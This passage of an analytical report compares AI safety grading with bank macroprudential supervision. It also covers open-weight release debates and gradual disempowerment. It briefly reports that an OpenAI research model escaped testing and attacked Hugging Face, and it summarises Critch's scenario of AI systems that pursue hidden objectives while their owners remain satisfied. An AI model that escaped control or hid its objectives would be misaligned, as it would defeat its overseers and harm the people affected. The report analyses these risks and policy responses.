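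These percentages count the combinations of assumptions in which a policy wins, so they are not probabilities that the policy is right. They also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Permanent control won 8% of the time with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The model also takes as an input how much harm a catastrophe would do, so someone who fears a pandemic and someone who mainly fears data theft could both use it and reach opposite conclusions. It is mainly useful for showing what to measure. Nobody yet knows how long real adversaries or defenders take to find a substitute, and the open-weight lag is only a rough guide, because much still has to happen between an AI model's release and a working attack or an installed patch.

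### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), an influential defence of open models, argues that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools, after allowing for existing defences. It found that research at the time was not good enough to show how large this risk was for most kinds of misuse.

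That standard suits a single release better than a long series. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. One more open model therefore added little on that test, but the absolute level was high, with the best models within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

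A developer can remove a closed model from the baseline by withdrawing it, but an open model stays there permanently and makes every later release look safer by comparison.

Openness also has real benefits. Researchers can study a model's internal workings directly, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, where nobody can cut them off or change the model without warning. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers with no phone signal can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model small enough to run on their phones. These are good arguments for open models in general, but they have little bearing on whether to publish a frontier model that can break into company networks.

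The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is better evidence for openness at the frontier. After OpenAI's closed research model escaped and attacked the platform, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The team first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as an attack. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company that developed GLM-5.2 has a poor safety grade, much lower than OpenAI's.

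One incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has compared how long the work would have taken with and without GLM-5.2. The attack came from a model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, so it isn't evidence about the safety of ordinary closed models.

Hugging Face recommended that commercial providers keep their safeguards and that security teams have their own vetted model ready for work those providers refuse. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked, which would not require anyone to publish weights. A victim using this mode would still have to send evidence of the break-in to another company, which in July 2026 might have been OpenAI.

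## Gradual loss of human influence through widespread adoption

People could lose control of their future even if every developer is careful, every model does what its users ask, and nobody uses AI to attack anyone. This could happen if AI took over so much work that companies and governments no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this argument. This risk is hard to detect by grading companies, because it can arise without any of them doing anything wrong.

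### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Institutions also rely on people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation, which gives the people who run them a reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may matter more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

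In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and by one estimate about 60% of national output pays for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyers' own work is worth paying for. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay wages, and businesses would then have less reason to make what former workers want.

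The same reasoning applies to governments. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to run good schools, and that reason weakens if its revenue comes from AI companies instead. Governments also need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without a healthy community behind it.

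People can lose influence to AI even if nobody wants that to happen. A company that has people check each decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps human officials may fear falling behind one that replaces them with AI. Expectations can speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer of them will train as accountants, and employers will have more reason to use AI.

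Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution may fail to correct another. If wages collapse, for example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. They say this would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their wealth to lobby against the tax, and AI-written media could persuade voters that handing over more control was good. In the milder outcome, which the researchers call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or land because automated businesses outbid them, and the researchers consider extinction a plausible result.

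### The production web and the slow build-up of harm

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar process four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, competing firms sell software that manages a company's staff. Managers use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that don't adopt it lose business. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mostly with one another, forming what he calls a production web. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people see that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

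Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what, but it always ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules too. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person. Critch still wants work on individual AI systems and companies, alongside efforts to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

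However, the AI in his story is not quite well behaved. Its real objectives differ from what the companies' own boards want, and the boards cannot tell. Most people would say that a system has malfunctioned if it keeps its owners satisfied while destroying their water supply. The account by Kulveit and colleagues requires less to go wrong, since each system can do its assigned job properly while the institutions using it drift.

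*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of one sudden event, such as an AI takeover, that ends or cripples civilisation. Accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost trust, which weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived makes them collapse.

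Like accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment is slow, but it needs no final shock and could happen while the economy is booming. The two would therefore look very different to anyone monitoring for them. Accumulative risk should produce more and more incidents, whereas people could lose influence while incidents became rarer and incomes rose.

### Would the owners lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes that its writer calls very rough, replies in detail to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The notes accept that wages might vanish but point out that people would still own shares and other property, and could have AI invest for them. Income would go to human owners, though only a small number of them. The writer thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The writer guesses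 that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either of those.

Whether competition would displace even the owners depends partly on how much it costs to provide for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all capital belongs to businesses that reinvest everything they earn, and the other half to businesses that earn the same rate of return but spend a fixed fraction, x, of their earnings on people and reinvest the rest. When the first group has grown G-fold, the second has grown G^(1 - x)-fold. The table shows the second group's share of all capital once the first has grown 10,000-fold, which would take almost a century at 10% a year.

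| Part of earnings spent on people | Growth of the businesses that spend it | Their share of all capital (start = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,310-fold | 39% |
| 10% | 3,981-fold | 28% |
| 30% | 631-fold | 6% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

If supporting people well cost 5% of an automated economy's earnings, competition would take generations to push them aside, and a tax on all businesses would remove the disadvantage of supporting them. If it cost 30%, the pressure to push them aside would be severe.

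Keeping people in charge may cost far more than keeping them fed, because a committee needs days for a decision that an AI system could make in seconds, and rivals won't wait. People could therefore keep their income long after they stop making the decisions. Similarly, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he has no say in tax rates or government spending.

British kings noticed that they were losing power, though defenders of the argument like such examples. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was beheaded. Kulveit and colleagues cite a better case, that of the English landowners, who held nearly all the advantages before the industrial revolution but still lost ground to factory owners. Both cases show that formal ownership can stop conferring power, but in both, other humans gained the power.

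The critic also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside. They could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own almost nothing would lose their influence whether it passed to a small elite or to nobody. The critic accepts that this loss could happen without anyone setting out to seize power.

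### Would people let it happen?

Slow change leaves time to respond. The notes suggest leaving much of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

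Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew, and that countries that held back on AI could lose influence to those that didn't. So resistance is likely to be most effective early, while people still have something to withhold, which weakens the case for waiting.

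*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about money and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on oil or other resources instead of taxes on people's work. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and their governments spend heavily on citizens, so they are better examples of how people can live comfortably with little political say. Norway also has a great deal of oil but remains one of the world's strongest democracies, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived. If the comparison holds for AI, strong institutions could survive the loss of income tax, and countries with weak ones are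 in more danger.

### Would it be a catastrophe, and when?

Handing decisions to AI is not a disaster in itself, and the critic thinks it could be a grave mistake not to do so if the AI were well-meaning and more competent than people, who are often selfish and badly informed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A hospital that lets AI plan its operations can reverse the decision if it still has staff who know how to plan them, but after twenty years it may have none.

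If humanity permanently lost its influence but everyone stayed healthy and well fed, the outcome would not meet a definition of catastrophe based on harm to a tenth of the world's population. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as a catastrophe, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Which definition to use is a judgement about what matters, so better forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

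The timing is very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues give no date but quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement, and it is far gloomier than most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over five years. On average, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of catastrophic results if current practices continued. But the survey doesn't help much with the date, because its threshold for catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a stock market crash could cause without any loss of human control.

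### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of the economy, among other measures. This share should fall if AI replaces human work on a large scale. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned from production in the country), according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026).

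The 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, whereas the lower figure covers only employees, so the ten-point gap between them is not evidence that AI has reduced workers' share. The employee share has also been drifting down, with interruptions, since about 1970. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few very large companies and older kinds of automation, all of which began long before chatbots.

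AI could lower employees' share of gross domestic income without replacing any workers. Suppose total income is 100 and employees receive 50 of it. If building data centres then adds 1 to chipmakers' profits and nothing to anyone's pay, employees still receive 50, but the total is now 101, so their share drops to 49.5%. Depreciation has a similar effect, because it counts as part of gross domestic income and AI chips lose their value quickly. A fall of this kind would come from spending on AI and would be little evidence of whether employers still needed people.

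Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar industries that adopted AI at different times. If labour's share of income fell in each industry soon after it adopted AI, and stayed level in industries that had not yet done so, AI would be a likely cause. But this would show only a loss of income. Employees who own shares through their pensions might get some of it back, and everyone would still have a vote.

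The share could also hold steady while people lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with unaided workers before AI competes with people directly. If these teams win business but their work reflects the assistants' values more than the people's, important work could drift away from what people want even though everyone on the teams kept their jobs. Detecting this would require studying who makes the decisions, perhaps by checking how often staff overrule the AI and whether those decisions are carried out.

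### What a company's grade could register

A developer influences how people use its products. Graders could test whether its assistant flatters users, encourages them to rely on it for decisions they would rather make themselves, or plays down unwelcome facts. The critic's notes describe a future in which customers increasingly prefer AI that tells them all is well, and companies sell it to them. A company that refused to sell such a product would deserve credit.

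The AI Safety Index already looks at companies' political activity, so its reviewers could mark down a company that lobbied against taxes on AI profits or against rules requiring a person to approve certain government decisions. They could also reward developers for publishing figures on which decisions their customers hand over to AI, since outsiders have no other good source for this.

No developer decides how many employers stop hiring, what a government does when its income tax revenue falls, or whether a ministry keeps officials who could do the work without AI. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility for AI's risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it, such as governments and regulators. A company scorecard covers only the developers, so it also omits the employers and public offices that adopt AI, although they make most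 of the decisions that the argument depends on.

Good conduct by a developer could speed up this loss of influence. A court might sensibly let a model draft its judgments after years of careful testing, but it would be reckless to use one that invents precedents. Making models more reliable and honest should improve a company's grade, but it also strengthens each office's case for replacing its staff with them.

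## Bank supervision before and after 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, bank supervisors mainly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to what would happen if many banks got into trouble at once. Governments have since added rules that take account of the whole financial system, and some researchers want similar rules for AI.

### What supervisors checked

A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with borrowed money, including customers' deposits, and partly with its owners' money, or capital. Losses fall on the owners first. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8 can lose 8 before it owes more than it owns, so supervisors require a minimum ratio of capital to assets. (The real rules give riskier assets more weight.)

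Supervisors also compared each bank with similar banks, much as a scorecard compares AI companies. In his speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, warned supervisors that such comparisons rely on the average bank behaving sensibly. They do not reveal reckless lending if every bank is doing it.

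The usual signs of risk were also misleading about timing. In a boom, borrowers repay their loans and property prices rise, so banks look safest shortly before a crash. Crockett argued that risk builds up in good times, when banks lend too much against overpriced assets, and turns into losses in recessions.

In June 2007, shortly before the British mortgage lender Northern Rock failed, its supervisor accepted the bank's own method for calculating how much capital it needed. The next month, the bank announced a higher dividend. By September, customers were queueing to withdraw their money. Northern Rock's capital ratio did not measure its dependence on investors who bought its packaged mortgages and lent it money for short periods. Those investors had pulled back from many lenders at once.

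### When every bank sells at once

A sensible response by each bank can leave all of them worse off. Suppose many identical banks each have assets of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8, and supervisors require a capital ratio of 8%. The price of the banks' assets then falls by 2%. Each bank now has assets of 98 and capital of 6, so its ratio is 6.1%.

The quickest remedy is to sell assets and use the money to repay debt. Capital of 6 can support assets of 75 (6 divided by 0.08), so each bank tries to sell 23. If only one bank does this, prices barely move and it gets back to 8%, but if they all do it, there are too few buyers. Suppose prices drop by another 3% and the banks get the lower price for everything they sell.

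| Stage | Assets | Debt | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8.0% |
| After prices fall by 2% | 98 | 92 | 6 | 6.1% |
| If one bank sells alone | 75 | 69 | 6 | 8.0% |
| If all sell and prices fall by another 3% | 72.8 | 69.7 | 3.1 | 4.2% |

Every bank ends up with a lower ratio than if nobody had sold. In this example, that happens whenever the selling pushes prices down by more than about 1.5%. Each bank is also still below the required 8%, and would have to sell nearly half of its remaining assets to reach it, which would push prices down again.

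No bank in the example was reckless, and a supervisor who examined only one of them would have told it to do what it did. Crockett gave a similar example about lending. A bank that expects a recession is wise to lend less, but if all banks lend less, the recession gets worse and more of their existing borrowers default.

### Microprudential and macroprudential supervision

Crockett called these two approaches microprudential and macroprudential supervision. The first tries to keep each institution from failing, mainly to protect its depositors. The second tries to limit the damage financial trouble does to the whole economy. He compared the financial system to an investor's portfolio. The investor cares about the total loss, and so about whether the investments would all fall together, whereas a microprudential supervisor gives each institution separate and equal attention.

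Crockett summed up the microprudential view as the belief that the financial system is safe if every bank in it is sound. He thought preventing every bank failure was unnecessary, because an economy can cope with an occasional one, and that doing so encourages banks to be careless. He also thought that trying to keep each bank sound might not keep the system safe, because the steps banks take to stay sound, such as selling assets in a panic, can cause a crisis.

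In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), Claudio Borio, an economist at the same institution, worked out what this meant for setting rules. A microprudential supervisor starts with each bank's own risk, and the risk to the system is whatever results. A macroprudential supervisor starts with the largest loss the system should risk, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much it adds to that loss. Two banks that are equally risky on their own could therefore face different requirements.

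Borio also argued that the most damaging crises usually start when many banks have made the same bet, often on property. He cited the crises in Japan, East Asia and the Nordic countries. Some crises do start when one bank fails and brings down the next, but he disagreed with the common view that this is the typical pattern. AI developers whose models share an undiscovered flaw would be in a similar position to banks that have made the same bet, even if the developers had no dealings with one another.

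Competition makes it hard for one bank to hold back. Borio asked whether a bank manager would accept a sure loss of market share during a boom in the distant hope of winning it back in a slump. An AI developer considering a pause while its rivals continue faces much the same choice.

These ideas were therefore available well before 2007. In the autumn of 2006, Crockett's successor, Knight, reported progress in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (Knight, 2006), but still saw analytical, institutional and political obstacles. The crisis began less than a year later. The right diagnosis was of limited use while supervisors lacked good measures of the danger and the authority to act on them.

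### CoVaR: the system's loss when one bank is in trouble

Banks commonly measure their own risk with value at risk, or VaR. A bank's 99% weekly VaR is the loss it should exceed in only one week out of a hundred. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) adapted this idea to measure how much risk to the financial system is associated with one institution's distress.

CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system on the condition that a particular institution is in a given state. When the institution is in distress, meaning that its loss equals its own VaR, the definition is

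Pr(system loss ≤ CoVaR | institution's loss = its VaR) = 99%.

The main measure, ΔCoVaR (delta CoVaR), is this figure minus the CoVaR in a typical week for the institution. If the system's VaR is 10% when a bank is in distress and 6% in a typical week for the bank, the bank's ΔCoVaR is four percentage points.

If returns follow a bell curve, ΔCoVaR at the 99% level is 2.33 × the system's volatility × the correlation between the institution's returns and the system's. Volatility means the standard deviation of weekly returns. The next table uses invented figures for two banks and a system volatility of 3%.

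| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own volatility | 4% | 2% |
| Correlation with the system | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bank's own VaR | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| ΔCoVaR | 2.1 points | 5.6 points |

Bank A can lose twice as much as B in a bad week, so a supervisor who looked at each bank by itself would worry more about A. But B tends to have bad weeks when other banks do, so distress at B coincides with a much larger loss for the system than distress at A does.

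ΔCoVaR can also identify small institutions that are "systemic as a herd". If a hundred small funds hold the same assets, the failure of one would do little damage by itself, but whatever ruins it will probably ruin the others too. If a large bank were split into a hundred identical small ones, each would therefore have the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original.

A high ΔCoVaR does not show whether a bank's troubles spread to others or the same shock hit them all. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated the measure from weekly share returns for 1,823 American financial companies between 1971 and 2013. They fitted a line to the system's worst outcomes instead of the average outcome, which an ordinary regression would use.

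### SRISK: the capital a firm would lack in a crisis

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, asked how much capital a firm would lack if the whole market fell sharply. A bank's failure is more harmful in a general crisis. In normal times a healthy competitor can often buy the bank and take over its business, but in a crisis its competitors are short of capital too.

Their formula is

SRISK = kD - (1 - k)(1 - L)W,

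where k is the required ratio of capital to assets, D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and L is the fraction of that value it would expect to lose in the crisis. They defined a crisis as a market fall of more than 10% in a month.

Take a firm with debt of 90 and shares worth 10, and a requirement of 8%. In normal times it has assets of 100 and needs capital of 8, so it has 2 to spare. Suppose its shares would lose half their value in a crisis. It would then have capital of 5 and assets of 95, and would need 7.6, so it would be 2.6 short. The formula gives the same answer:

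0.08 × 90 - 0.92 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.2 - 4.6 = 2.6.

Brownlees and Engle add up the capital shortfalls of all firms to get a total for the system, which they describe as roughly what a government would have to spend on a rescue. They count firms with spare capital as zero, because those firms would probably not give it to competitors during a crisis. The AI Safety Index has no comparable total for AI companies.

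### How well the measures worked

SRISK was good at identifying dangerous firms. In early 2005, the firms with the highest SRISK included Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. By the end of 2008, Lehman had gone bankrupt, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, and the government had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

SRISK gave much less warning of when the crisis would come and how bad it would be. Total SRISK for large American firms stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, then rose to about $800 billion in September 2008. Citigroup and the insurer AIG looked adequately capitalised until the summer of 2007 but later had some of the largest shortfalls. Because SRISK uses share prices, a calm market can make the system look safe.

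Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to avoid this problem with a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, which uses features such as a firm's size, borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. They found that the measure's value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of realised ΔCoVaR during the crisis. That is useful but leaves most of the outcome unexplained. They advise regulators not to use ΔCoVaR as a target or to set taxes.

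SRISK can also understate the danger, since a staff note from the Federal Reserve (2020) found that it is generally lower than a properly defined expected shortfall. For example, suppose a bank would have 2 units of capital to spare in half of all crises and be 2 short in the other half. The average is zero, but the surplus in one crisis cannot cover the shortfall in another, so the expected shortfall is 1.

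Which firms appear dangerous also depends on the measure used. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) compared SRISK, ΔCoVaR and marginal expected shortfall, which is a firm's average loss when the market falls sharply. On most days, no American firm was in the top ten of all three. SRISK ranked firms roughly by total debt, and marginal expected shortfall ranked them roughly by ordinary sensitivity to the market. Nobody can settle which ranking is right, because nobody can observe how much each firm contributed to a crisis, even afterwards.

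In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) asked whether such measures are good enough to justify stricter rules for particular banks. They defined a measure's reliability as the share of truly risky banks it could identify beyond reasonable doubt. Using daily returns for the 200 largest American financial firms, they estimated a reliability of 39% for marginal expected shortfall and 6% for CoVaR. These figures are generous because the researchers assumed that the measures are correct in theory and limited only by too little data.

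A regulator that cannot tell which banks are risky could instead require every bank to hold more capital. Danielsson and colleagues took the expected cost of crises as 2.64% of national output a year, and the cost of high capital requirements for all banks as 0.72%. If a tenth of banks are risky, targeting them is cheaper only if the measure's reliability is at least

(2.64 - 0.72) / (2.64 - 0.1 × 0.72), or about 75%.

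At 39% reliability, the targeted policy would cost about 1.64% of output a year, more than twice as much as the blanket one. A regulator willing to act on weaker evidence would catch more risky banks but also burden more safe ones. If it is equally hard to tell which AI developers add most to the total risk, a high minimum standard for all frontier developers may work better than special rules for a few.

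### What governments changed after 2008

The international Basel III rules, agreed after the crisis, raised the minimum capital requirement for every bank and added requirements that depend on the state of the system. One of these is the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up when lending is growing unusually fast, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Supervisors decide when to require it, guided by how far the ratio of credit to national income is from its long-run trend. They can release the buffer when trouble comes.

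The buffer would have prevented the forced selling in the earlier example. If each bank had started with capital of 10.5 instead of 8, the first fall in prices would have left it with capital of 8.5 and a ratio of 8.7%. If supervisors had then released the buffer, each bank would have had to meet only the basic 8% requirement and would not have needed to sell.

International rules also require the largest and most connected banks to hold a permanent capital surcharge of between 1% and 3.5%. If a large bank's failure would do a hundred times as much damage as a small bank's, and each had a 1% yearly chance of failing, regulators would have to reduce the large bank's chance to 0.01% to make the expected damage from the two equal.

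Supervisors also run stress tests in which all large banks estimate their losses in the same imaginary recession. This can reveal that many of them would lose money on the same assets. Most of these tests capture the effects of forced selling less well, because they do not fully model how the banks' own reactions would move prices.

All three tools still place the duty on individual firms. A bank must hold its own capital, and regulators can penalize it if it doesn't, which keeps the rules enforceable. But the size of the duty now depends partly on conditions across the system and on the harm the bank's failure would do to others. An AI developer's legal duties could work the same way without making the developer responsible for everything its competitors do.

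These reforms did not end banking crises. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to fall under the strictest American rules when it failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. Its size was a poor guide to the danger, because several other medium-sized regional banks had taken the same risk and had similar losses. The government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and one other failed bank to stop a wider panic.

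Firms also have reason to fight the label "systemically important". The insurer MetLife sued over its designation, arguing that it would put the company at a disadvantage, and won in 2016. In 2023 American regulators made it easier to designate such companies, and in 2026 they proposed partly reversing that change.

### Mehta's proposal for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. It starts there because companies often have their most capable models in-house before release, and product rules mostly do not cover them. The plan leaves open-weight releases and the public's use of AI for later.

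Mehta wants company staff, outside testers and government evaluators to report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would look for patterns across companies, such as a technique that gets around safeguards at two of them, and pass the reports to groups with plans ready for each kind of threat. He suggests two American agencies as coordinator but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to make companies report incidents, so the scheme would start as a voluntary trial.

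The other half of the plan is a set of measures that decide how strict a company's safeguards must be. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems.

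Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research assistant that a leading developer uses internally. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the system can do, the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is then 6.4 × 10^25, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25, so the company's partial disclosure moves the system into that tier.

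The second measure counts the hours experts spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers who are independent or have fuller access. In the example, the company's own team worked 1,200 hours, a contractor 400 and a government institute 80. The weighted total is 588 hours, because the company's team is not independent and the institute had limited access. An alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

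| Measure | Imaginary system | Mehta's illustrative standard |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | Strictest tier from 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The company would have to isolate the system from most of the network, stop it from changing code that other products use, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

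Mehta says the weights and thresholds are placeholders, and small changes to them can reverse a verdict. He counts each hour of testing by the company's own team as 0.3 of an hour because that team isn't independent. If he had used 0.7, the weighted total would have been 1,068 and the system would have passed on testing. Companies would also have an incentive to argue for favourable scores. Banks did this when they calculated the riskiness of their own assets, and regulators eventually limited how far a bank's figure could fall below the one produced by the standard method. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same reason.

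The capability surge index is the part of the plan closest to macroprudential supervision. It tracks how fast compute-at-risk is growing across the most important developers, along with test results on dangerous capabilities and on long tasks. When the index rises quickly, all of these developers face stricter requirements, even those whose own conduct has not changed. As with the countercyclical buffer, the coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose the response.

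The index has a weakness because it scores autonomy and reach relative to other systems. If every developer made its systems twice as autonomous, each system's autonomy score would stay the same, and compute-at-risk would not rise unless the developers also used more computation. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a moving baseline is also what makes marginal risk misleading. The test results in the index might catch some of the change, but fixed definitions of each level of autonomy would be better.

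Relaxing the rules in quiet periods is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. A bank can use its released capital to absorb losses, but if AI capabilities stop improving at a level that can already help someone cause a catastrophe, the danger remains. Mehta supports relaxing the rules partly for political reasons, because he thinks rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

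### Where the comparison fails

CoVaR and SRISK depend on market prices, which respond within minutes to what thousands of investors know about a bank. But an AI developer's share price is a poor guide to the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the price leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. A more dangerous model could raise the price if it were more profitable.

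AI researchers also have near misses and tests, but no catastrophes from which to estimate how often one happens or which developers contribute most. Adrian and Brunnermeier's banking data covered six recessions and several financial crises, yet their 99% measure still depended on the system's 22 worst weeks. Danielsson and colleagues found that even this kind of record was too short to identify dangerous banks reliably.

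Bank capital has no good equivalent in AI either. The money a bank sets aside can cover almost any kind of loss, but a thousand hours of testing cannot compensate for a pandemic. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the Federal Reserve system, concludes from a mathematical model that monitoring cannot make up for a lack of prevention when the harm is irreversible. It also finds that adding more AI agents does not spread the risk if they all run on the same underlying model. The paper's figures are illustrative, and the economists have not fitted their mathematical model to real systems.

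One recommendation is to limit how far institutions depend on any single model. That would reduce the chance that they all fail together, but using more models could also mean more developers, each with its own chance of causing a disaster.

Governments can often stop a banking crisis after it has begun. As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere, and it can also buy the assets that everyone is trying to sell. In the forced-selling example, a large enough purchase would have prevented the second fall in prices. Nothing similar could recall an escaped AI system or a published set of weights, so an AI regulator would have to rely much more on prevention.

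This also changes how much individual failure a regulator can tolerate. Crockett could say that an occasional bank failure was not the problem, because a failing bank usually does great damage only if it brings others down with it. One AI developer's model could cause a catastrophe by itself. Regulators therefore need to supervise each AI company strictly as well as monitor the risk from the whole system, and in this respect the case for checking companies individually is stronger for AI than for banks.

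Finally, no single regulator can reach every developer. Banking has no world regulator either, but an international committee in Basel agrees on standards, and each country applies them to the banks it supervises. This works reasonably well because a foreign bank usually needs a country's permission to open branches and take deposits there. Mehta hopes for a similar arrangement, and thinks common standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would discourage developers from moving to places with weaker rules. But a developer elsewhere can publish a model's weights without asking any of those governments, and people in all those jurisdictions can download the weights the same day.

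## What a measure of system-level risk would contain

AI has no equivalent of CoVaR or SRISK, so a measure of its total risk would have to include several quantities. The table lists the eight cases discussed so far, how each could lead to harm, and which quantity would show it.

| Case | Route to harm | Would a company's grade register it? | Quantity that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Attackers choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards | Only in the grade of that model's developer | Safeguards on the weakest available model |
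| Pledges and laws | Every developer stays within its own limit, but the risks add up | No | Number of developers above a capability threshold |
| Competitor clauses | Companies weaken their safeguards one after another, each citing a rival | Each clause, but not the combined effect | Safeguards on the weakest available model, over time |
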